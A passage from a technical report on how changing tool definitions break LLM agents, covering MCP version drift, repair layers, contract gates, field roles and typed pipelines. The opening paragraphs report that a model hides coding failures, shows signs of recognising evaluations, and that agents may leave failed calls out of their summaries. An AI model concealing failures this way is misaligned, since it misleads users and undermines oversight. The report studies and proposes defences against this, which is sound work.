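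*What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a news report that Astra is twice as likely to hide coding failures. A doubling could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%, so a developer can't infer from it how often to expect the problem. The rate could also be higher in ordinary use than in tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, and a missing file that looks staged may be one of the clues.

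This failure differs from silent ingestion because the agent gets an explicit error but doesn't tell the user. It also shows the limits of Sethi and colleagues' finding that a clear error signal leads to honest answers. Their model had one question to answer and one failed call to explain, whereas a coding agent may finish most of a long job and leave the failed part out of its summary. A validator could catch many such omissions without judging any data, by comparing the harness's log of every failed call with what the agent tells the user.

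## Tests of tools that change after an agent has learned them

Tools also change for ordinary reasons, such as a new option or a security fix. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 9,273 published versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of a server's original tools and removed another 22.1%. Many modifications only reworded a description, but others changed what a call must contain or what it does.

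### Three kinds of schema drift

Suppose the shop updates `refund_order`, which until now took an `amount` in cents. An agent that learned the old version requests a refund of 4999.

| Update | Effect on the old call | Visible in the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Renames `amount` to `amount_cents` and requires it | The tool rejects the call | Yes |
| Keeps `amount` but describes it as dollars | The shop refunds $4,999 | Yes |
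| Starts reading `amount` as dollars, with no change to the definition | The shop refunds $4,999 | No |

A rejected call does the least harm, because agents usually notice an explicit error. When a tool's definition changes but the tool still accepts the old call, an agent has to read the new definition to avoid misusing the tool. When only the tool's behaviour changes, reading the definition doesn't help.

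### One call, two kinds of repository

GitHub's own MCP server has a tool for creating code repositories, with an optional field, `private`. Leaving the field out is perfectly valid:

```json
{
  "name": "create_repository",
  "arguments": { "name": "project-x" }
}
```

This call creates a public repository in version 1.3 and a private one in version 1.4, which GitHub (2026) published on June 17. Kim and Kang (2026) confirmed the change in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* by running both releases against a local program that recorded their requests.

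The update made the tool safer, so the dangerous direction is backwards. A model that has read the 1.4 definition can correctly omit `private` and still get a public repository if a 1.3 server runs the call. This is possible because an MCP call carries the tool's name and arguments, but doesn't identify the definition that the model read:

1. The harness fetches the 1.4 definition and shows it to the model.
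2. The model writes the call without `private`.
3. The call waits, for example for the user's approval.
4. Meanwhile an operator rolls the server back to 1.3, or the harness loses its connection and reconnects to an older copy.
5. The harness sends the call unchanged, and the 1.3 server makes the repository public.

Kim and Kang reproduced the failure with a rollback and with old and new copies of the server running side by side. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote calls to an artificial tool in OpenAI's Codex, and the tool's default changed while each call awaited permission. All 12 delayed calls had the new effect, although the server had announced the change. These tests show that the failure can happen with real software, but operators probably rarely roll back a server while calls are waiting.

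Microsoft's Azure server has a similar pair of releases. In version 2.0.0-beta.31, the call turns on public network access. The next release, beta.32, added an option for public access that is off by default, so the same call leaves it off.

The simplest defence is to set the important fields explicitly. With `private: true` in the call, both GitHub versions create a private repository. This doesn't work for Azure, because beta.31 has no option for public access and always turns it on.

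Kim and Kang also found real tools whose behaviour changed while their definitions stayed the same. In version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database server, a call could modify the database even in read-only mode. Version 0.22.6 rejects the same call. An older release of MCP's reference server for Git allowed a file to be created through a particular argument, and a later release blocks this. Both changes are security fixes, and an agent can't tell from the definition whether it is using the fixed version.

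One way to find such changes is to send a tool the same request at intervals and compare the answers. *ProbeID* (2026) did this with 59 real tools and found that four had drifted after a day. But three of the four belonged to a weather server, whose answers are supposed to change.

### What a changed definition costs the model

In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) measured how well a model uses a tool that works as before but is presented differently. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, 300 dialogues from the DICE-Bench benchmark, each of which originally came with a single tool. They then renamed the tool's parameters, edited its description (for instance, by adding examples with old field names), or added a distractor tool with an overlapping description.

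| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Dialogues lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stale description | 76.0% | 74.7% | 4 |
| Renamed parameters | 76.7% | 76.0% | 2 |
| One distractor tool | 75.7% | 71.0% | 14 |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% | 15 |

The losses from stale descriptions (1.3 percentage points) and renamed parameters (0.7 points) are too small to support a firm conclusion, because accuracy on the unchanged tools varied by up to three dialogues between runs. The 4.7-point loss from the distractor accounts for nearly all of the combined loss.

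Of the 22 calls that the changes broke on DICE-Bench, 20 were invalid or incomplete, and the other two contained a wrong value. The model often failed to name any tool. In the main runs, distractors mostly didn't make it call the wrong tool.

Renaming looks harmless here partly because the model could read the new names before it wrote its call. An agent that reuses an old definition or a saved workflow doesn't see the new names first. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, agents that store records of successful tool use rarely track which version of the tool a record applies to. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) proposes a partial fix, a system that records which tools each saved skill depends on and revises the skill when those tools change.

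Liu and colleagues found larger losses in longer tasks, which needed an average of 4.4 tool calls. They had a language model rewrite the source code of 123 servers, using 11 kinds of change from real version histories. Performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding tools did harm, as in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' test, while removing redundant ones did almost none. Modifying tools also did clear harm, unlike in that test. The two results may be compatible, because Liu and colleagues' modifications could change what a tool does, and one bad call in a chain can spoil the next.

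### Validation and a single repair

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also built a repair layer, SchemaShield-Lite, which needs no retraining of the model. It handles each call as follows:

1. Code checks that the call names an available tool, has the required fields and structures its arguments correctly. A valid call goes ahead.
2. If the call names no tool, the model chooses again from the available ones.
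3. If the call is still invalid, the model receives the conversation, the tool's current definition, its own invalid call and a list of the errors. It gets one attempt to correct the call.

With all the changes in place, the repair raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on DICE-Bench from 71.7% to 81.3%. On 200 examples from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, with up to three distractors each, accuracy rose from 58.0% to 80.5%. The repair did not break any calls that were already correct.

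Running the same prompt again gave accuracies of only 72.7% and 61.0%. Telling the model that its call was invalid and listing the available tools gave 75.3% and 62.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the specific errors and the attempt to correct them.

After the repair, the model's accuracy on DICE-Bench is higher than the roughly 76% it achieved before the tools changed. The repair fixed 29 dialogues, but the model had already failed 10 of them with the original tools. The gain of nearly ten points therefore overstates how much drift the method undid, though it is still a gain for the user.

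How much the repair helps depends heavily on the model. On the leaderboard examples, it raised a larger Qwen model's accuracy from 63.5% to 84.5%, but Llama 4 Scout's only from 63.5% to 66.5%, because Llama often named no tool even when asked again. The tool changes had reduced GPT-4o mini's accuracy only from 86.5% to 84.0%, and the repair brought it back to 86.0%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the repairs increased token use by 33% on DICE-Bench and 47% on the leaderboard examples.

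A repair triggered by validation can't fix a call that is valid but wrong. The GitHub call without `private` is valid in both versions, so SchemaShield-Lite would let it through. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a different guard on tools whose arguments had changed form, including a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The guard reduced schema violations by about 9 percentage points and wrong argument names by about 6, but wrong values by less than 1.

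### Pins, hashes and registries

Developers can also try to stop a changed tool from reaching the agent unnoticed. There are three common ways to do this:

- **Version pinning:** The harness runs one exact release of a server until somebody approves another.
- **Definition hashing:** The harness stores a short fingerprint of the approved definition, usually computed with the SHA-256 algorithm. Any edit to the definition, however small, changes the fingerprint.
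- **A contract registry:** A central store holds the approved rules for each version of each tool, and a validator checks every call against them.

Pinning is the strongest of these for software that the developer installs, because it can stop even changes that don't appear in a tool's definition. But it also delays security fixes. A developer who had pinned DBHub at 0.22.2 would have kept a version whose read-only mode allowed writes. Pinning also may not hold constant everything that affects a tool's behaviour. *ProbeID* reports that when some servers were reinstalled at their recorded versions, three tools behaved differently, perhaps because other packages that they rely on had changed.

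A developer can't pin a remote service that somebody else updates. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry and found 370 that had moved to a different host under the same name. The registry keeps a history of each server's description, packages and addresses, but developers can't use it to look up an old tool definition because none of its 72,606 version records includes one.

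A hash detects any change to a definition, but it can't show whether the change matters. It would flag both GitHub's new default and a corrected spelling mistake, and it would miss the changes in DBHub and the Git server. Telling the agent to check again is not a reliable substitute. In eight of Kim and Kang's trials, agents were supposed to reread the schema, but no request for a fresh definition reached the server.

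Pinning also has a drawback when calls are waiting. Kim and Kang prepared six calls under GitHub's version 1.4, three with `private: true` and three without `private`, then retired that version and left only 1.3 running.

| Policy | Calls with `private: true` that ran | Calls without `private` that ran | Unintended public repositories |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Run only on the original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
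| Allow the other version for every call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Decide call by call | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The last row is Kim and Kang's own method. A program reads the server's source code in advance and works out what each form of the call does in each release. When the model writes a call, the harness records whether another approved release would keep the effect within what the user allowed. Somebody has to write and review a profile for each tool, and the program still couldn't analyse 3 of 32 releases because they had changed too much. A small team would probably find it easier to pin the version and have the agent rewrite the blocked calls.

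### A contract gate on 35 unsafe requests

In *ToolContractGate*, Gupta (2026) built a contract registry with a validator. Each contract lists a tool's permitted versions, input schema, and required permissions, and states whether the tool may write or delete data. The validator runs ten checks, including one that the caller is using the right tool for the contract.

Gupta tested the gate on 35 unsafe requests and 10 safe ones. Schema checks alone detected only the 8 unsafe requests with malformed input, such as missing fields or invalid values. The full gate detected all 35 and flagged none of the safe ones. It blocked 29, referred 3 for human review and only issued a warning for the other 3, which were too large.

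However, Gupta wrote the test cases, and each unsafe request breaks a rule that the gate was built to check. The perfect score therefore shows that the program works as designed, but not what share of real changes it would catch. The 8 also depends on how many cases of each type Gupta wrote. Still, the cases include clear examples of what a schema can't express, such as a request to close a ticket under a contract for creating one.

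The gate also checks the interface file against a stored hash of the approved version, but none of the 45 cases tested this check, and switching it off changed no result. In a separate test, the gate detected an edited file only after a restart. The hash covers a stored copy of the interface, so the live service could change while the file still matched.

### When to ask the user again

Many harnesses ask the user to approve a tool before the agent may call it. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examines what happens to that approval when the tool changes. One example is Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. Version 0.1.35 added an optional `shell` field, which lets the agent choose the program that interprets a command. All old calls still work, so the new version passes a compatibility check, but the user never approved letting the agent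 choose that program.

Ameur and colleagues looked at eight products, including the official MCP libraries, VS Code and Claude Code. They tested some with a server that widened its file-reading tool mid-session, and relied on source code or documentation for the others. They couldn't determine what Claude Desktop and Cursor do. None of the other six products asks for approval again when a tool starts accepting more. VS Code, for instance, links the approval to an identifier based on the tool's name, which stays the same.

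Asking after every change would be tiresome. The researchers compared successive versions of 39 servers, using 604 releases from a 21-month period, and counted how often each rule would trigger a question about an existing tool.

| The harness asks again when... | Questions |
|---|---:|
| Anything in the definition changes | 2,004 |
| The input schema changes | 1,197 |
| The input schema may allow something new (SchemaCaps) | 645 |
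| Some old calls may no longer be valid | 617 |

The compatibility rule and SchemaCaps trigger questions almost equally often, but about different changes. Of 580 changes that kept every old call valid, 412 allowed something new. The compatibility rule accepts all 412 without a question, while SchemaCaps triggers one for each. Many of these changes are probably harmless, such as a new limit on the number of results. In their own labelling, the researchers confirmed that at least 76 gave the agent a meaningful new power, such as control over where data goes.

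Somebody who used all 39 servers would get about 31 questions a month from SchemaCaps, or 74 including those about newly added tools. At that rate, many people would presumably start approving changes without reading them. SchemaCaps also doesn't check descriptions or output schemas, so it would miss a refund tool whose description changed from cents to dollars, or an order lookup that renamed `total` to `order_total`.

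### Repairs that run but give wrong results

A changed interface can also break ordinary code, including the harness and its validators. Developers can have a language model repair the code, but the repaired program may run without errors and still be wrong. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this with 73 tasks based mostly on documented changes in Python, Node.js and the SQLite database. One change made Python's `sum()` function more accurate, so new totals no longer matched those already stored in a ledger.

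The models saw the old program, extracts from the release notes, and a typical input with its old output. They repaired the program by choosing among prepared pieces of code. The researchers accepted a repair if it passed checks on the typical input, then tested it on hidden inputs. In a second condition, the repair also had to pass a check on one edge-case input, which the researchers wrote from the release notes to test the change. In a later experiment, three of the models wrote whole programs instead.

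These are the shares of all attempts that were accepted but wrong:

| Model | Prepared code, typical input | Prepared code, with edge input | Whole program, typical input | Whole program, with edge input |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5% | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 11% | 2% | 23% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16% | 2% | 12% | 3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21% | 5% | Not tested | Not tested |

Chen and colleagues also ran every possible combination of the prepared pieces. The typical input alone let through 41% of the wrong combinations, and adding the edge input cut this to 6.5%. The 41% depends on which wrong options the researchers included. With a larger set of options, the typical input let through 28%, and adding the edge input cut this to 4.5%.

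Adding the edge input helped least with the whole programs written by GPT-5.6 Luna. Among Luna's wrong programs that ran without errors, 71% passed the typical input and 48% still passed when the edge input was added, compared with 52% and 11% for gpt-oss-20b. Luna wrote only 23 such programs, so its figures are rough, but a stronger model's remaining mistakes may well be harder to catch.

A model can also write the edge inputs. When a separate copy of Luna saw the release note but not the program, testing with up to three of its inputs per task cut the share of wrong repairs let through from 41% to 7%. The expected outputs came from the old program rather than the model, which was sensible because when gpt-oss-20b predicted the outputs for its own tests, those tests rejected 61 of 94 correct programs. Luna also judged poorly which old outputs a repair still had to reproduce. Keeping only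 the inputs whose old outputs it said still applied raised that share from 7% to 16%, because it had discarded many of the inputs that revealed the change.

This kind of check needs a release note and a working copy of the old version. If a remote service changes its behaviour without notice, the developer may have neither, unless someone saved earlier requests and their results.

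## What types, contracts and field roles can guarantee

If two tools have precise schemas, a checker can compare the schemas before either tool runs and rule out some kinds of failure for every possible result. Testing a program on a few inputs can't rule out failures on the others. How useful the schema check is depends on what the schemas describe.

### When one tool can feed another

Suppose a developer wants to pass a field from tool A's result to an argument of tool B. As far as the schemas are concerned, the connection is safe if B's input schema allows every value that A's output schema allows. If $V(S)$ is the set of values that satisfy a schema $S$, the rule is

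$$V(A_{\text{out}}) \subseteq V(B_{\text{in}}).$$

If tool A can return even one value that tool B doesn't accept, a chain that passes A's output to B can fail. Suppose the shop's order lookup also returns a status and, for some orders, a tracking number.

| Field in A's result | Argument of B | Does the rule hold? | Value that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tracking_number`, an optional string | `tracking_number`, a required string | No | A result without the field |
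| `status`, one of `paid`, `shipped`, `cancelled` | `status`, one of `paid`, `shipped` | No | `cancelled` |
| `total`, any number | `amount`, an integer | No | 49.5 |
| `total`, an integer | `amount`, any number | Yes | None |

In the first row, B tracks parcels. An order that hasn't shipped has no tracking number, so the lookup correctly leaves the field out, and the agent has nothing to put in the next call. Both tools follow their schemas, but the chain still breaks, or the model invents a tracking number. The developer can fix this by having the harness call the parcel tool only when the field is present.

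In the second row, B drafts delivery updates, and the chain works until somebody cancels an order. By the same rule, A can safely stop returning a value, and B can safely start accepting a new one. Adding a new status to A's results may break every tool that receives it, even though the change looks harmless.

Under this rule, the third connection fails even if the shop has always stored its totals as whole numbers, because the schema allows 49.5. A validator that runs on the actual result has only one value to check, so it blocks fewer chains that would have worked. However, it finds the problem mid-task, when an earlier tool may already have charged a customer.

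*DataFlow-Harness* (He, Wong and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this rule to data pipelines that an agent builds step by step. Its program accepts an edit only if the pipeline contains no loops and each step's output fields are compatible with the input fields of the steps that follow. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted 12 tasks ten times each and succeeded in 83.3% of runs with these restricted edits, compared with 91.7% when it wrote ordinary scripts. Adding written guidance on building pipelines raised the success rate with restricted edits to 93.3%.

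The check alone therefore didn't make the agent more successful. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the scripts could contain any Python code, while the edits could use only the platform's own building blocks. He and colleagues also point out that a pipeline can pass both checks and still do the wrong thing.

### What MCP lets a checker express

A checker can apply the rule only if A has an output schema, which MCP did not support until its June 2025 revision added `outputSchema` and `structuredContent`. A checker can now compare two MCP tools before an agent calls either of them.

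The revision of July 2026 opened tool schemas to the full JSON Schema language. An output schema can now describe any JSON value, such as a plain list, and a schema can state conditions that link one field to another. This helps with the missing tracking number, because the lookup's schema can include a condition like this:

```json
"if":   { "properties": { "status": { "const": "shipped" } } },
"then": { "required": ["tracking_number"] }
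```

A checker can now infer that every shipped order has a tracking number, so the connection is safe if the harness calls the parcel tool only for shipped orders. With a plain `required` list, the developer would have to make the tracking number required for all orders or optional for all of them.

Conditions also make schemas harder to compare automatically, so a checker may be unable to produce a result for complicated ones. MCP does not record which result supplied an argument, so someone has to give the checker that information before it can apply the rule to a chain.

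### Why a refund of $4,999 passes

The compatibility rule does not catch the unit error, in which the refund tool reads cents as dollars, even when the schemas are reasonably strict. If `total` must be a positive integer and `amount` must be a positive number, every valid `total` is also a valid `amount`, so the rule holds.

A limit on the amount helps only a little. If the refund tool accepts at most $500, it rejects 4999. But a $3 order has a total of 300 cents, and the tool would read 300 as dollars, which is under the limit, so the shop would refund $300.

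A field role records what these schemas leave out: the quantity, the unit and the currency or, for an identifier, what kind of thing it identifies. JSON Schema validators normally ignore keywords they don't recognise, so a developer can add roles to existing schemas under a new keyword:

```json
"total": {
  "type": "integer",
  "x-role": { "quantity": "money", "unit": "cent",
              "currency_field": "currency", "order_field": "order_id" }
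}

"amount": {
  "type": "number",
  "x-role": { "quantity": "money", "unit": "dollar",
              "currency": "usd", "order_field": "order_id" }
}
```

The first definition belongs to the lookup's output and the second to the refund tool's input. Before a refund, the harness compares them:

1. **Type:** 4999 is a number, so it passes.
2. **Quantity:** Both fields hold money, so it passes again.
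3. **Unit:** One field holds cents and the other dollars. The harness blocks the call, or divides by 100 and sends 49.99.
4. **Currency:** The lookup's `currency` field must contain `usd`.
5. **Order:** The order number in the lookup's result must match the one in the refund call.

The third step catches the unit error. The fifth catches the refund that uses another order's total, because the 2950 came from a result about order A-1010 and the refund call is for A-1001. Roles can also stop an agent from using a customer number as an order number, even when both are strings. They can't distinguish an order's total from its shipping fee unless the developer uses a more specific label than "money".

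All of this assumes the harness can trace the amount to the lookup's `total`. It can if code passes the data. If the model writes the argument, the harness receives only a number and has to search earlier results for a match. That search fails when two orders cost the same or the model has calculated a partial refund.

The shop could instead put the unit in the data. The lookup would return `{"value": 4999, "unit": "cent"}`, and the refund tool would require `"unit": "dollar"`. An ordinary schema check would then reject the object if the model copied it unchanged. But the model may change the unit to "dollar" without converting 4999, and the check would accept the result.

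### Systems that label fields

Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, use roles to produce training examples for agents. Their generator first builds a chain of tools and runs it, and only then has a model write a question that the chain answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorts the tools' parameters into four roles without human help:

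- **Control:** what the task is about, which stays the same throughout the chain.
- **Data-flow:** values that must come from an earlier tool.
- **Temporal:** limits on time, such as a date range.
- **Configuration:** settings of one tool that have nothing to do with the user's request.

A chain might find a company, retrieve its financial statement and calculate its growth. The generator adds a tool to a chain only if earlier outputs can supply all its data-flow inputs. To match an output to an input, it compares their roles and data types and checks a recorded mapping between tools, because fields with the same name may hold different things.

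The generator checked that the parts of each chain fitted together, but only 2,587 of the 3,203 chains it produced (80.8%) were valid. The four roles also describe where a value comes from, not what it measures. A refund amount is a data-flow input whether the tool uses cents or dollars, so these roles alone wouldn't catch the unit error.

*SchemaRouter* (Cho, 2026) stores the unit, source type and licence for each of 166 fields from 19 tools, mostly scientific databases. A model identifies what the user wants to know, and ordinary code then chooses the tools and fields and attaches these labels. For example, the code links "bulk modulus" to a field named `k_vrh`, and it can restrict a search to measured rather than calculated values.

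The labels clearly improved attribution. In a test with 110 questions, 62% of SchemaRouter's answers cited a licence string that only the schema contained, compared with at most 1% for the alternatives. The design almost guaranteed this gap, since only SchemaRouter gave the answering model that text. SchemaRouter's answers were correct 71% of the time, compared with 70% when the model received every field of every tool and 66% when a model chose from the full list. These differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

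Neither trial measures how much role labels alone help prevent bad handovers. Ouajdi and colleagues didn't compare their generator with a version that had no roles. Cho removed the source and licence labels in one test but never removed the units. SchemaRouter attaches units to an answer but doesn't compare them between tools.

In the closest thing to such a test, Cho stopped the router from using source types to choose tools. The share of questions for which it chose exactly the right tools fell from 94% to 87%. Labels can evidently help a router choose tools, but this doesn't show that a unit label would stop a bad refund in practice. A direct trial would run the same chains with type checks alone and then with both type and role checks, and count how many wrong and correct calls each version blocks.

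### Compiling a chain before it runs

If an agent writes a whole chain as a program, a compiler can check all the handovers at once. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this in Scala, a programming language with strict types. Wherever the program calls the model, it specifies a task and the type of the result. The model writes code for the task, and the compiler checks that code against the specified type and the functions available at that point. If the check fails, none of the code runs, and the model receives the error messages and can try again.

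In one example, a program prompts the model to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a whole number. The model's code subtracts the 50 but returns a sentence instead of a number. LACUNA rejects the code as a whole before it runs, so the balance stays at 100. If the error appeared only when the code ran, the balance would already have changed.

A compiler can also enforce field roles if the developer turns them into types. Zhao and colleagues don't test units, but the refund could look like this, with the bodies of the functions left out:

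```scala
case class Cents(value: BigDecimal)
case class Dollars(value: BigDecimal)

def orderTotal(orderId: String): Cents = ...
def refund(orderId: String, amount: Dollars): Unit = ...

refund("A-1001", orderTotal("A-1001"))
// Error: found Cents, required Dollars
```

The model should respond to this error by converting the amount. But it could instead take the bare number out of the total and wrap it in `Dollars(...)`. That code compiles and refunds $4,999. The developer can prevent this by hiding the constructor, so only a tested conversion function can turn cents into dollars.

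Performance was lower with the checks. Zhao and colleagues compared LACUNA with ordinary tool calling on 392 customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark.

| Model | Ordinary tool calling | LACUNA |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 33.2% | 29.1% |

The abstract describes the 76.0% as "on par with the baseline agent", which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 14 percentage points. On the retail tasks, which are most like the shop example, DeepSeek solved 58.8% with LACUNA and 80.9% without it. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the programs DeepSeek wrote for those tasks, compared with 8.6% on a separate benchmark of search questions. For Gemini, the rejection rate reached 89% on telecom tasks.

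The loss may come from writing Scala rather than from the type check, since the test changed both at once. Zhao and colleagues expect that training models to write typed code will help.

The compiler also can't guarantee that a run will finish. A program that compiles may issue a refund and then crash because the next service is down, and the compiler can't undo the refund. It also relies on the declaration that `orderTotal` returns cents, which it can't verify.

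### Tables with typed columns

Data engineers have a similar problem when one program passes a table to the next. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (Sheng, Montana and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a column changes from whole numbers to decimals. The step that adds up the column still runs, but the next step expects a whole number and breaks.

The company behind this work, Bauplan Labs, treats data contracts as types. Each step declares the columns of its input and output tables, their types, and whether a column may have missing values. Montana, Marc and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Usual Type(s)*, describe a newer version of the system, which checks these declarations in three stages:

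1. While a developer or an agent writes the code, a standard type checker looks for mistakes in the Python steps.
2. Before the pipeline runs, the platform compares each step's declared output with the declared input of the next step, much as the compatibility rule requires.
3. During the run, the platform checks each actual table before saving it.

The third stage is needed because a step's code may not match its declaration. If a step declares a column that its code drops, the declarations are still consistent with each other, and the problem shows up only in the actual table.

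The contracts can also label a column with its origin. In an example with Titanic passenger data, two tables have a `tclass` column of the same type, but one covers only first and second class. A later step can use the label to specify which column it means, so the label works as a field role.

The currency of the fares, by contrast, appears only in a text description, "Ticket cost (British pounds)". A person or a model can read the description, but the type checks don't use it. If a developer changed a step to convert the fares to dollars and kept them as decimals, all three stages would still pass.

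Bauplan also limits the damage from errors it finds late. It runs each pipeline on a separate branch of the data and publishes the new tables only if every step succeeds. Sheng and colleagues built a formal model of this design and found that, after a failed run, an agent could start work from the abandoned branch and later merge its incomplete tables into the live data. An agent that issues refunds doesn't have this protection, because it can't make a payment on a branch and discard it afterwards.

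Montana and colleagues base their design on more than a year of running millions of jobs. This experience is good evidence that mismatched tables are a real problem, but neither paper measures how many failures the contracts prevent.

### Conditions before and after a call

A contract can also depend on what the agent has already established. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) give each tool $t$ a precondition $P$ and a postcondition $Q$, written $\{P\}\,t\,\{Q\}$. The notation comes from Hoare logic, a method for proving that programs are correct. The harness keeps a store of trusted facts, $S$, and runs the tool only if $S$ satisfies $P$. It then updates the store with the result $r$ as follows:

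$$S_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} \text{Update}(S, r) & \text{if } S \text{ and } r \text{ satisfy } Q, \\ S & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The paper works through an example in which a user asks about today's weather in New York:

1. The store contains the location. Each weather tool requires only that a location exists, so the harness can run either of them.
2. The first tool returns a temperature of 72 and the condition "sunny". Its postcondition also requires humidity, so the harness discards the result and marks the tool as failed.
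3. The second tool returns the same temperature and condition, a humidity of 65, a wind speed of 10 and a pressure of 1013. The required fields are present with the right types, so the harness adds the result to the store.
4. The model tells the user that it is sunny and 72°F, with a wind of 10 mph.

The rejected result would have answered the question, since the user hadn't asked about humidity. Neither result contains a unit, so the model must have added °F and mph itself. If the second service reports wind in metres per second, the real wind speed is about 22 mph, and the contract still accepts the result. The postcondition also doesn't compare the returned location with the requested one.

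Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate on three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real MCP servers. These are the average success rates with and without the checks:

| Version | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both checks | 57.0% | 38.0% |
| Postconditions only | 52.5% | 34.5% |
| Preconditions only | 46.2% | 30.9% |
| Neither | 37.6% | 27.2% |

The best of the five competing methods reached 51.5% with GPT-5.2 and 34.2% with DeepSeek. For both models, removing the postconditions lowered the score more than removing the preconditions, which suggests that checking results was more useful than checking preconditions. But the three groups contain only 118 tasks, so the 4.5 points GPT-5.2 lost without preconditions amount to about five tasks.

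ToolGate rejected 29.4% of tool calls on this benchmark. It rejected 17.6% before they ran, most often because of made-up values such as invalid file identifiers, and 11.8% afterwards, most often because the results were empty.

Rejecting empty results would have caught the people search that returned nothing for `vice_president`. It would also discard a correct answer when a customer has no open orders. The rejection figures don't separate these cases, so it isn't clear how often ToolGate discards good results.

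Writing contracts by hand takes work. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) instead uses models to infer them from documentation and records of successful calls. On 102 simulated tasks, agents succeeded 98% of the time with the inferred contracts and 99% with the reference ones. But these contracts mainly list what information a tool needs and produces, such as an event identifier. Inferring whether an amount is in cents may well be harder, especially if the documentation doesn't specify it.

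### Missing parts in 835 agent configurations

Formal methods can also check how a developer has set up the agent as a whole. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) defines a typed lambda calculus, a small formal language for describing an agent's model calls, tools and loop. Liu gives machine-checked proofs that a correctly typed agent either returns a value of the right type or stops at a failed check, and that an agent limited to $n$ steps finishes within $n$ steps. Both results assume that every tool call returns, so they don't cover a service that hangs.

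Liu turned the theory into a program that looks for errors in the configuration files where developers specify an agent's model, instructions and tools. The program reported at least one error in 786 of 835 files from GitHub (94.1%).

| Error | Files |
|---|---:|
| No tool that ends the agent's loop | 483 |
| No instructions for the model | 282 |
| No model specified | 51 |
| No limit on the number of steps | 1 |

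Most of these agents probably work. More than half of the files are for CrewAI, where users define tools in Python and the framework itself ends the loop. Liu also checked 50 errors from other frameworks by hand and found that 27 (54%) were real. In the other 23 cases, the missing part was in the Python code or in the settings of the computer that ran it.

When the program also read the Python code, 27 of the 28 errors it still reported were real. A more careful version of the first rule found only 88 files with no apparent way to end the loop. The proofs apply to agents written in the formal language, and a configuration file often describes only part of an agent.

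λ_A also can't check what the tools pass to each other, because it treats their inputs and outputs as plain text. The total 4999, a truncated piece of JSON and an error message all have the same type, so every tool can feed every other tool under the compatibility rule. Liu suggests richer types for structured results as a later extension.

### Missing schemas, wrong labels and false values

A tool without an output schema could return anything, so the rule allows it to feed only a tool that accepts anything. Most tools in Shi and colleagues' audit had no output schema, so a checker would have to either block most chains or let them through unchecked. Developers can write the missing schemas from results they have seen, but they may miss rare cases, such as a cancelled order.

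Wrong labels can do more harm than missing ones. Suppose the lookup returns a total of 4999 cents and the refund tool also takes cents, so the chain works. If somebody then mislabels the total as dollars, the role check finds a mismatch and multiplies the total by 100 to convert it to cents. Because of the check, the shop refunds $4,999 instead of $49.99.

A correct label can also become wrong when a tool's behaviour changes but its definition doesn't, as happened with DBHub. The shop can test for both problems by regularly looking up an order whose price it knows. If an order for $49.99 comes back as 4999 with the label "dollar", either the label or the tool is wrong.

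A value can be false even when the schemas are complete and the labels are correct. Suppose a faulty cache returns a total of 2950 for order A-1001, which is too low. The total is a positive integer, the label correctly describes it as cents, and the order number matches the request. The call passes all five steps of the role check, and the customer gets too little. A postcondition could require the total to match the payment service's record of the charge, but the harness would have to fetch that record first.

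## Trials of checks on what the model writes

Even when two tools' schemas fit together, the model may write a call that leaves out a field or has text where a number belongs. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) reports that parsing errors account for nearly 38% of task failures in production agents. Developers can restrict what the model can write, or check the text afterwards and ask the model to correct it.

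### Allowing only valid text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token. Constrained generation removes the tokens that would break the schema. After `"amount":` in a refund call, for instance, an integer field allows a digit but not a quotation mark. The software that runs the model sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and scales up the others:

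$$P_{\text{new}}(t) = \frac{P(t)}{Z} \quad \text{for each allowed token } t,$$

where $Z$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens.

Suppose the model would write `4999` 50% of the time, the text `"$49.99"` 40% of the time, and `2950`, which is another order's total, 10% of the time. With the constraint, $Z$ is 0.6, so the probability of `4999` rises to 83% and that of `2950` to 17%. Every call is now valid and more are right, but silent errors are also more common.

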